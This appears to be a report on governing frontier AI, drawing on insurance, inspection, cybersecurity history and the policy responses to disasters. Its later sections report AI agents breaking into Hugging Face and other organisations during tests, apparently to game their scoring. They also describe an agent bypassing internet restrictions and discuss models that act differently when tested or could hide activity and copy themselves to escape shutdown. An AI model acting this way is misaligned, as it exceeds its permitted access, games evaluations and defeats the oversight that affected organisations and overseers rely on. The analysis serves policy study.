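### When insurers prevent accidents

Insurance can make accidents more likely, because a company that won't bear the loss has less reason to avoid it. Economists call this moral hazard. In a 2025 paper, Trout examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer, though it did not fund the paper.

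He finds insurers most useful against rare, very large accidents that harm outsiders rather than customers. Customers can stop buying a product that hurts them, but people who live near a power plant have no such influence. Insurers also do more when they specialise in one industry, when their policyholders own them, and when one insurer covers the whole market, because otherwise competitors benefit from safety research they did not pay for.

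Some of his evidence comes from pollution. Compulsory insurance improved the record of oil and gas drillers, and insurance for storage tanks and oil spills seems to have reduced large accidents. He expects no such benefit from the American fund that pays for oil spills, because it is financed by a flat tax on each barrel, which is the same for careless and careful companies.

Frontier AI fits part of this description. Trout thinks being judgment-proof distorts the biggest developers' decisions less than other factors do. These developers are racing for customers, their founders tend to be overconfident, and rivals can copy their safety research. One company's disaster could also ruin the reputation of all the others. He concludes that insurers could counter these tendencies, but only if governments design the insurance requirement well.

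| | A requirement Trout expects to achieve little | The one he prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and users of AI | A few frontier developers |
| Amount of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Risks covered | Many everyday harms, with catastrophes excluded | Named catastrophes, with no exclusions |
| Who may insure | Anyone, including a company's own subsidiary | Financially strong outside insurers |

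Insurers would not offer the second kind voluntarily. From conversations with them, Trout expects them to charge 6 to 10 per cent of the sum insured each year for cover of a few hundred million dollars, and most to refuse to go much beyond $500 million. He would encourage the developers to set up a jointly owned insurer, and threaten to make the insurance industry provide one if the developers don't.

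The price of such a policy would give the company in the example little reason to take the precaution. Taking it lowers the expected payout on $2 billion of cover by only $6 million a year, so no reasonable discount could repay the precaution's $1 billion cost. The insurer would have to act as an inspector and refuse to cover the company unless it took the precaution.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, doubt that insurers would do this well and base their case on cyber insurance. Trout accepts that insurers would struggle to tell a careful developer from a careless one and might set premiums by crude measures such as a company's size. He replies that even a crude premium would discourage companies from releasing models too fast or too widely. But it would not reward a developer for making a model safer.

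### What insurers cover now

Existing insurance mostly covers small harms. In 2025, brokers expected ordinary business policies to pay for most AI failures seen so far, such as false information or copyright breaches, because the policies did not exclude them. But insurers had begun to add exclusions, and Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, was preparing some for generative AI. Start-ups including Armilla, Testudo and Trout's employer were competing to help insurers price AI risks and sell dedicated cover.

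Catastrophes are almost entirely uninsured. Trout reports that existing policies nearly always exclude events such as war, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers' caution is understandable. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists the classic conditions for insuring a risk, which include accidental losses, a limit on the largest loss and enough information to estimate it. A home insurer can expect that most of the houses it covers won't burn down on the same night, but a fault in one AI model could affect thousands of businesses at once.

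A company also has little reason to insure against claims that nobody can bring, as noted in comments published on the Institute for Law and AI's page *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). Lawmakers have been moving away from liability. The European Union abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025). California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers liable for some harms. SB 53 relies on disclosure instead.

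### What could an inspector check?

Some protections for AI come close to ballast tanks in being easy to inspect and hard to remove.

Security equipment is the best candidate for inspection. To steal a model, a thief must copy its weights, the numbers that training produced, and a device could limit how fast data leaves the building. If the weights fill two terabytes and the device lets through one megabyte a second, copying them takes 23 days, long enough for someone to notice. An inspector could test the device.

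Containment, which means keeping a system under test away from the internet, is harder to check. One wrong setting can let the system out, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated. Other software monitors AI agents by recording what they do and alerting a person, but as with a blowout preventer, having it installed doesn't show that it will work. An engineer can also switch it off after the inspector leaves, just as a ship's engineer can fit a magic pipe.

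Tests for dangerous abilities measure how a model behaves on one occasion, and a model that detects that it is being tested may behave differently afterwards. A law could require developers to run these tests, but passing them would prove less than having equipment such as a second hull does.

AI also has no equivalent of a port that every model must enter. A developer can use a new model internally for months before selling it. An inspector would have to visit the company and its data centres and see much more than the finished product.

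### What auditors want and what laws require

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes inspections of this kind. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and could see training records, interview staff and study a model's internal workings. They would check the company's claims about misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models and data, and social harms such as addiction. Because developers change their systems often, each finding would lapse once the facts behind it changed.

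The proposal grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At level 1, the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2 the auditor sees more confidential information and assesses the company as a whole. At level 4 the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon, but acknowledge that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

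The society that certified the Erika worked for the ship's owner, and AI auditors could have a similar conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties, stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and create a body to supervise auditors and withdraw their accreditation. They also want research into other ways to pay for audits. Some of the contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI and might gain from demand for these services, but the proposed safeguards would bind those organisations too.

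The laws passed so far require less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to say how they use outside assessors, but not to hire any, and it limits financial penalties to $1 million (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety plans, and gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident.

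The European Union's AI Act is stricter. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand access to examine the model, fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and require it to withdraw the model from the European market. Withdrawal is the closest AI law comes to detaining a tanker, though the company could still use the model elsewhere.

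### Safety cases for AI

If officials don't know which equipment makes an AI system safe, they can ask the developer for a safety case, a written argument that the system is safe, as Britain does with oil platforms. In the simplest safety case, the developer would argue that a model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, and give test results as evidence. Once models have that ability, the developer would have to show either that its safeguards would hold even if the model tried to get round them, or that the model would not try. The last claim is the hardest to support, since a trustworthy model and a deceptive one would both behave well in tests.

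Safety cases for AI are also hard to time. Kierans and colleagues argue that a safety case made just before release comes too late, because some dangers arise during development, as when a model escapes or someone steals it. But before training starts, the developer has no model to test and can only forecast the model's abilities. A workable scheme would probably need a decision before training, based on forecasts and on the security of the data centre, and further decisions during training, before internal use and before release. Oil platforms change far less often than AI models, so their operators seldom have to revise their safety cases this much.

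Somebody must also be able to reject the safety case. Companies have most of the expertise, but a developer that judges its own case has a strong incentive to accept it. Private auditors could do the job if they did not depend on developers for their income. A government agency would have the authority, but it would need to hire people whom AI companies can pay far more. Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice send the European Commission a report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable. Unlike the operator of a North Sea platform, they do not have to wait for approval before going ahead.

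## Have cyberattacks been brought under control?

A North Sea operator needs approval before pumping oil, but software makers have rarely needed it before selling a program. Their programs contain flaws, attackers exploit some of these flaws, and makers and users repair the damage. No cyberattack has brought down a society, which is why optimists about AI cite this record. But cyberattacks haven't become rare the way large tanker spills have, and the cost of attacks has probably risen. Losses from internet crime reported to the FBI rose from $1.4 billion in 2017 to $16.6 billion in 2024, though much of that was fraud rather than hacking, and better reporting may explain some of the rise.

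### From the Morris worm to NotPetya

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. It spread through flaws in common software and easily guessed passwords. Morris apparently meant no damage. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway, in case someone had faked the answer. Copies built up until computers stopped working. By a rough estimate, the worm reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet.

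Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and distributed fixes within about two days. Within weeks, the US Defense Department's research agency was funding an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University, the first of its kind, so that future victims would know whom to contact.

WannaCry, a worm that spread in May 2017, locked the files on each computer it infected, and its makers demanded $300 to release them. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of the health service's trusts, and hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The worm used a flaw in Windows that America's National Security Agency had kept secret for its own spying, until someone stole and published the agency's attack tool. Microsoft had released a fix 59 days before WannaCry, but many owners had not installed it.

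Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, stopped the worm partly by accident. He noticed that it tried to contact a web address nobody owned, and he registered the address to study the worm's spread. The worm was programmed to stop if that address ever responded.

NotPetya followed six weeks later. Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It used the same Windows flaw but also stole passwords, so one unpatched computer could expose a network of patched ones. It displayed a ransom demand but destroyed data permanently. The American government put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. To do this, it needed a copy of the directory that controlled its logins. NotPetya had wiped every copy except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline.

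### How people repair software

A researcher who finds a software flaw usually tells the maker privately and allows it a fixed time, often 90 days, to write a fix, called a patch. The maker publishes the patch, and response teams, of which there are now hundreds, warn the organisations most at risk. If an attack succeeds anyway, the victim disconnects the infected machines and restores its data from backups.

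The weak point is the delay before owners install a patch. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so an owner who waits may be in more danger after the patch comes out than before. Hospitals and factories often wait because they fear a patch will stop old equipment from working.

Software makers have also had limited reason to prevent flaws. Their licences usually exclude liability, so customers bear most of the cost of flaws, an externality. The European Union has begun to change this. From December 2027, its Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most products that contain software to design them securely and supply security updates.

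### What states have promised each other

In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 norms for how states should behave online in peacetime. For example, a state should not deliberately damage another's critical infrastructure or knowingly let attackers operate from its territory. The UN General Assembly asked all states to be guided by them, but the norms are voluntary.

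That December, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian intelligence officers with that attack and with NotPetya, and Russia denied involvement. Inspectors cannot check in advance whether a state is keeping the norms, and working out who broke them can take months. The United States took seven months to publicly blame North Korea for WannaCry. The norms have at least given governments agreed grounds for complaint, and the European Union imposed sanctions over both 2017 attacks.

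Treaties on cybercrime are binding but do not restrain states' own hacking. The Budapest Convention of 2001 requires its members, now about 80, to outlaw offences such as breaking into computers and to help each other collect evidence. Russia and China have not joined, and Russia pressed instead for a UN convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024 and more than 60 states signed in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect only after 40 states ratify it. Human-rights groups fear that governments will use it to demand evidence against dissidents, and technology companies fear that governments will prosecute researchers who look for security flaws in good faith.

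### Why has no attack brought down a country?

In 2012 the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in which attackers would derail trains, contaminate water and shut down the power grid. No such attack has happened, perhaps because defences improved, attackers held back, people could repair the damage, or the country was lucky.

Ukraine provides some evidence that cyber defence has improved. Russian hackers caused power cuts there in 2015 and 2016. When they attacked the grid again in April 2022, Ukrainian specialists and foreign companies blocked them.

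Attackers also have reasons to hold back. Criminals need victims who can pay, and the gang whose 2021 attack led to the closure of America's largest fuel pipeline said it wanted money, not trouble for society. States may fear retaliation, but in a war they might stop holding back. American agencies reported in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had kept hidden access to American power, water and transport systems, in some cases for at least five years, apparently to prepare for a conflict.

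The evidence for repair is the most consistent. In 2015 Ukrainian engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. In November 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took online services down after an attack, but benefit and pension payments continued, according to Daily Sabah's *Cyberattack on UK's pensions department 'enabled' by AI*. That month Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach of its export permit system and had the system running again three days later, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). Repair may also explain some of the restraint, since an attack the victim can undo in hours achieves little.

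Repairing the damage from a cyberattack sometimes only moves the loss to someone else. In October 2026, hackers took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, over four times the previous record for such a theft. Binance replenished 98 per cent of the affected assets, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). But it had set aside its own money to cover the losses, and investigators said that $2.4 billion was already where no company could freeze it, according to Yaffe-Bellany and Volz's *Binance's $6.3 bn hack signals the start of a risky era*. Other losses are permanent. After a 2024 attack on a London blood-testing service, a hospital trust found that a delay in getting a test result had contributed to a patient's death.

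Luck clearly helped with WannaCry and at Maersk. It helped again in 2024, when a Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, investigated why logging in to a computer took half a second longer than usual. He found that someone had spent years gaining the trust of a volunteer project to plant a backdoor in software that was about to spread to servers worldwide. Without luck, these attacks would have done more harm, though people could probably have repaired most of it. Nobody has yet had to restore a large country's power, water and communications all at once, when each depends on the others.

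### What insurers learned

The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its property insurers for the damage NotPetya caused. They refused to pay because the policies excluded hostile or warlike acts by a government. New Jersey courts sided with Merck in 2022 and 2023, holding that the exclusion applied only to military action. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024.

The insurance market Lloyd's of London then required cyber policies sold there from March 2023 to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Businesses can therefore insure against an ordinary ransom demand, but often not against the kind of attack Panetta feared. The exclusion is also hard to apply, because an insurer may need to decide on a claim before anyone knows who was behind the attack.

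Insurers have had some success in getting their customers to improve security. When ransom claims surged around 2020, they raised prices and began to insist on backups and a second check at login. But they mostly rely on questionnaires to assess security, and know too little about which precautions prevent losses. This is one reason Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could make AI safe. With a colleague, they also found that after an attack, lawyers often discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong, because a court might see it. Insurers then lose the information they would need to learn from the attack.

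### The failed controls on encryption

The United States once tried to stop encryption software from spreading instead of repairing the harm afterwards. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1970s academics invented encryption methods that anyone could use, and the NSA feared that foreigners would adopt them and become harder to spy on. According to Vermeer, the agency tried and failed to end public funding for the research. It had more success in 1979, when it began talking openly with universities and both sides accepted a limited security review of new work.

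This consensus broke down once banks and online shops needed encryption too. The government classed strong encryption as a munition, and for much of the 1990s companies could generally export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so a computer that tests a million a second can try them all in 13 days. Each extra bit doubles the time, and a 128-bit key would take far longer than the age of the universe at that rate. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days by using other people's computers when they were idle.

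US export controls could not keep strong encryption from people determined to have it. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program that soon spread abroad over the internet. His supporters later printed its code as a book, which they could export legally. American companies lost sales to foreign competitors, and courts questioned whether the government could restrict code at all. By 2000 the government had dropped most of the controls.

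Vermeer thinks the policy very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, though not among the users who worried the government most. It also left many programs with the option of using weak export-grade encryption, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick browsers and websites into using it. Vermeer notes that weakening encryption for export was also implicated in flaws that researchers found in police and emergency radios in 2023.

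Export controls on AI chips avoid the main difficulty because customs officers can stop chips at the border. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, so a government that tried to restrict them would face much the same problem as the NSA.

### How good AI has become at hacking

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked AI's hacking ability by estimating how long tasks would take a human expert, then finding the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months for the best models, then revised the doubling time to 4.7 months in February 2026. The revised estimate is within the range of four to seven months that the UN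 panel cited for software tasks.

Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. The test can no longer measure such models properly, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more and these models solve almost all of them. Many of the human task times are estimates rather than measurements.

AISI also has models attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of them, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The table includes results for a later version of the model.

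| Simulated network | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended) | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (undefended) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy took five months to build and has no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models found routes its designers had not intended. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

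The test made the attack easier in some ways. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. But AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could get into some share of British company networks unaided.

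Even a low success rate would matter at $168 per attempt. If attackers had such a model without safeguards, 100 attempts would cost them $16,800. If only five succeeded, each successful break-in would cost about $3,400.

### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

Attackers are already using AI, mostly to do familiar things faster. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the attacks exploited no new weaknesses but had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. Canada's government said much the same of the activity in its own networks, WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reports. The evidence in individual cases is often thin. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's prime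 minister, Andy Burnham, confirmed that attackers had used AI against the pensions department, but his office said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested it.

Those who think AI favours attackers point to how long repairs take. The security specialist Goncalo Magalhaes says in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) that AI has made finding weaknesses cheap "while fixing them still runs at human speed". Suppose a hospital takes 30 days to install a patch. It is safe if attackers need 60 days to turn the published patch into a working attack, but exposed for 29 days if AI cuts their time to one day. Haigh's advice to deal with vulnerabilities within hours would close that gap, but few hospitals can follow it.

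The argument for defenders is that they can use the same tools as attackers, and use them first. A software maker can use AI to find flaws in its code before selling it, and each flaw it removes is gone for every customer. AISI says defenders have already reported significant advances in finding flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports Haigh's point that the tools and standards needed to resist AI-powered attacks already exist.

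Defenders' head start depends on how long the best models stay under their developers' control. AISI found that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The NCSC expects open models comparable to Astra to be available during 2027. AI may therefore help large software companies, which can find and fix flaws quickly, while leaving hospitals and small firms that run old systems worse off.

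### What repair depends on

The cybersecurity record is a precedent for tolerating harm and repairing it afterwards. This works only if the victim survives, someone notices the attack, and the repair reaches most people before the next attack. AI-assisted hacking still mostly meets these conditions, though faster attacks leave less time for repair. Other kinds of misuse may not meet them, such as using AI to help make a dangerous virus. Deaths can't be reversed the way lost data can be restored from a backup, and a vaccine would take far longer to distribute than a software patch.

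Loss of control over an AI system is harder still to repair. Hutchins could study WannaCry at leisure because the worm could not change its behaviour in response. AISI's *Incident Report* describes AI agents under test that have already acted against real people and organisations without permission. A more capable system might hide what it was doing or copy itself elsewhere before anyone could switch it off.

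Patching also relies on owners who want their software to be safe, as Maersk did when it repaired its computers. An attacker who has downloaded a dangerous model has no reason to install an update that makes it refuse his requests, and the model's developer cannot recall the copy.

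## Do disasters bring new rules, and have the AI incidents of 2026 done so?

If nobody can withdraw a dangerous AI model once it has spread, rules to prevent its spread need to exist beforehand. Governments often write safety rules only after an accident. The Torrey Canyon spill led to compulsory insurance for tankers, and the Piper Alpha fire led to safety cases for oil platforms. Some people therefore expect a small AI disaster to bring the rules that could prevent a large one.

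### When a problem meets a solution

The political scientist John Kingdon studied why the American government takes up some problems and ignores others. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he concluded that three things usually have to be true at once: people recognise a problem, someone has a workable solution ready, and the politics are favourable, perhaps because the public mood has shifted or new leaders have taken office. He called the short periods when this happens "policy windows".

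The rules adopted after a disaster have often been proposed before it. Around 1960 Senator Estes Kefauver was trying to regulate drug companies, mainly because he thought their prices were too high, but his bill stalled. Then Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold mostly in other countries, had caused severe birth defects. Congress passed a version of the bill in 1962. It required companies to prove that new drugs worked, although the problem with thalidomide was its safety.

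A sudden disaster can open a policy window. Thomas Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, calls such disasters focusing events, because they make citizens and officials pay more attention to a problem and often press for solutions. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. More damage and more news coverage generally brought more attention, but the result also depended on who was already working on the problem. When the Exxon Valdez ran aground, oil-spill legislation had been stuck for 14 years, and Birkland credits public outrage with ending the deadlock. Engineers and seismologists used each earthquake to argue for research and safer buildings. No comparable group did this after hurricanes. After the accident at Three Mile Island, supporters and opponents of nuclear power largely blocked each other.

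Attention to one disaster can also leave a country less ready for another. Thomas A. Birkland found that the focus on terrorism after September 2001 contributed to a decline in the US government's ability to manage disasters, which Hurricane Katrina exposed, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's page about him.

*Policy Shock* (2017), a book edited by Edward Balleisen of Duke University and three colleagues, covers oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. Responses ranged from cosmetic measures that hid inaction to reorganised agencies and stricter standards. The concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), argues that not every crisis brings regulation. It suggests that American mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy changed little, and cites the 1990 American programme against acid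 rain as a reform that needed no crisis. The editors chose cases in which some regulation usually followed, so the book can show how governments respond to a crisis but not how often they do so.

While the project was under way, Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, listed what seemed to separate significant reforms from cosmetic ones:

- The government had already put work into reforms that opponents had blocked.
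- The harm was severe, with clear villains and victims.
- People felt that the same thing could happen to them.
- Someone told a convincing story about what had gone wrong.
- Similar events kept happening.

Disasters often took a decade or more to bring new rules. The strength of the response did not depend on the size of the disaster alone. Deepwater Horizon was a far larger spill than the Exxon Valdez, but Balleisen wondered whether the response to it had been mostly cosmetic.

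### Why Chernobyl led to treaties and Three Mile Island did not

On 28 March 1979 a cooling fault and operator mistakes caused a reactor core to partly melt at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left the area. The American regulator tightened its rules on training and emergency planning, and the nuclear companies founded an institute to inspect their plants. Other governments studied the accident but did not agree on a treaty. The harm had stayed inside the United States, which could correct the faults without other countries' help.

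On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and fallout spread across Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident two days later, only after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation. Within five months, governments had adopted two treaties, one on warning other countries of nuclear accidents and one on helping them afterwards. They could do this quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already employed lawyers and nuclear experts and had members on both sides of the Cold War. But neither treaty made reactors safer, and governments did not adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994.

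Covid-19 did far more harm than Chernobyl, but governments took longer to agree on a treaty after it. They decided to negotiate one in December 2021 and adopted it in 2025, without the United States. The treaty gives nobody direct power to enforce it, and negotiators left the rules for sharing samples of dangerous microbes unfinished. By 2025, governments had also spent years arguing over whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory.

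Writers on AI governance who compare these cases with the ozone hole point to five conditions that seem to help a disaster produce an international agreement.

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Ozone hole | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An established body able to draft a treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clear cause | Yes | Yes | Strongly suspected | Disputed |
| Direct harm to several countries | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
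| Governments with compatible interests | Little need to agree | Yes | Yes | Only in part |
| A solution ready to adopt | Mostly domestic | Yes | Nearly | In part |
| Result | No treaty | Two treaties in five months | Montreal Protocol in about two years | A treaty after more than three years of talks |

The five conditions make a useful checklist, but four cases are too few to show which matter most. The ozone hole suggests that a clear cause helps but is not essential, because scientists had not yet confirmed that CFCs were responsible when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The conditions also do not guarantee a treaty. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, which received the same severity rating as Chernobyl, governments agreed only to a voluntary action plan, even though the IAEA was in place to respond.

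### Would a warning shot slow down AI?

People who write about AI often call a focusing event a warning shot. Some argue that one would help, because the risk from AI seems abstract and politicians will take it seriously once they have seen a real case. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a mild example. It caused no large-scale harm, but it made politicians notice what AI could do. Within a year, governments had signed a non-binding declaration at a summit Britain held at Bletchley Park and had begun to set up AI safety institutes.

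Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks relying on warning shots is a mistake. In her view, an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. She imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients because it has decided this would reduce cost and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some people start debating end-of-life care instead.

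Elmore's practical advice is to spend the time before a disaster explaining the danger. One reply is that campaigners who expect policy windows should also act differently, for example by keeping draft laws ready and saving their credibility for when politicians are listening. Elmore agrees, so the disagreement is mainly about emphasis. The Exxon Valdez spill supports both views, since the outrage it caused got a law passed that people had been working on for 14 years.

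The economist David Tan doubts that even a disaster everyone understands would slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two rivals trying to be first to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). In the model, a catastrophe would hurt both equally, whichever one caused it.

Suppose a successful system is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side, and costs 10 to deploy. The system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. If it isn't safe, each side loses 500. The side that goes first can expect 80 from success, minus 100 for the risk of catastrophe and 10 for the cost, which comes to −30. The side that lets its rival go first can expect −100, because it faces the same risk but gains nothing from success. Each would therefore rather deploy first than let the other do so.

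If a warning shot convinces both sides that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, each figure falls by 100. The advantage of going first is still 70, because the size of the catastrophe affects each figure equally.

| What changes | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a catastrophe costs each side 500) | −30 | −100 |
| A catastrophe costs each side 1,000 | −130 | −200 |
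| Whoever deploys an unsafe system must also pay 400 | −110 | −100 |
| The two sides share the prize equally | −70 | −60 |
| The chance that the system is safe falls to 5 per cent | −480 | −475 |

A disaster that makes both sides fear catastrophe more could even speed up the race, if each trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose each side thinks its own system is 80 per cent likely to be safe and the other's only 60 per cent. Going first is then better by 170 if a catastrophe counts as a loss of 500, and by 270 if it counts as a loss of 1,000.

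Tan thinks a disaster could deter the race if it led governments to impose liability or make the rivals share the prize, as in the third and fourth rows of the table, although the paper's abstract says flatly that warning shots will fail to do so. Because nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone, developers would have to put up the money beforehand and lose it if they deployed a system that independent experts had not certified.

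The last row shows another exception. It uses the same formula, but the warning shot changes how likely the rivals think a catastrophe is, rather than how bad they think it would be. A real accident could plausibly convince them that the technology will almost certainly fail, in which case neither gains by going first.

Another assumption of the model is that the rival will deploy if you don't. If both held back, each would get 0, which is better than any result in the table. Tan acknowledges that a 2025 RAND study, in which the two sides could choose to cooperate before a race began, found that cooperation could be stable if the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the advantage of going first. A warning shot is therefore more likely to help if it comes early, or if each side can check that the other is holding back.

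### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to work out how the test would score them. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source.

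Anthropic announced at the end of July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, and disclosed a fourth incident in September. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to the White House in November about more recent cases. These included rogue AI that had disrupted banking services, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026).

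OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and in September it announced a wider pause after another agent bypassed its internet restrictions. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Members of Congress introduced a first bill in July, but most official responses came in September or later.

| Response | Date | Binding or voluntary | Position by 1 December 2026 |
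|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | August and September | Voluntary | Each company decides when to resume |
| White House accord with six companies | 29 September | Voluntary | No formal enforcement |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation | Public in September | Can compel evidence under existing law | No new rules |
| Lawsuit against OpenAI | 29 September | Would bind OpenAI if it succeeds | Seeks an order against unauthorised access |
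| White House task force | 4 October | Advisory | Report due around February 2027 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Binding if Congress passes it | In committee |
| American AI Security Act | 10 November | Binding if Congress passes it | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Began as a draft in June | Binding if Congress passes it | An author is rewriting it |

None of these American responses had created a new legal duty for AI developers by December. The accord came closest to a common standard. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it is one page long. The companies promised to monitor models during training and use, have a separate team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that President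 Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding".

Voluntary promises can still have legal effects. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that such commitments may come to define reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court deciding whether a developer was negligent could then ask why the developer had no outside auditor.

Congress also heard the case for liability. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired a September hearing on rogue AI, summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to testify.

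### Rules that might miss the next incident

The Hugging Face breach prompted two members of the House to introduce the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system, and fine it up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. As written, the bill might not have applied to the breach, because it covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

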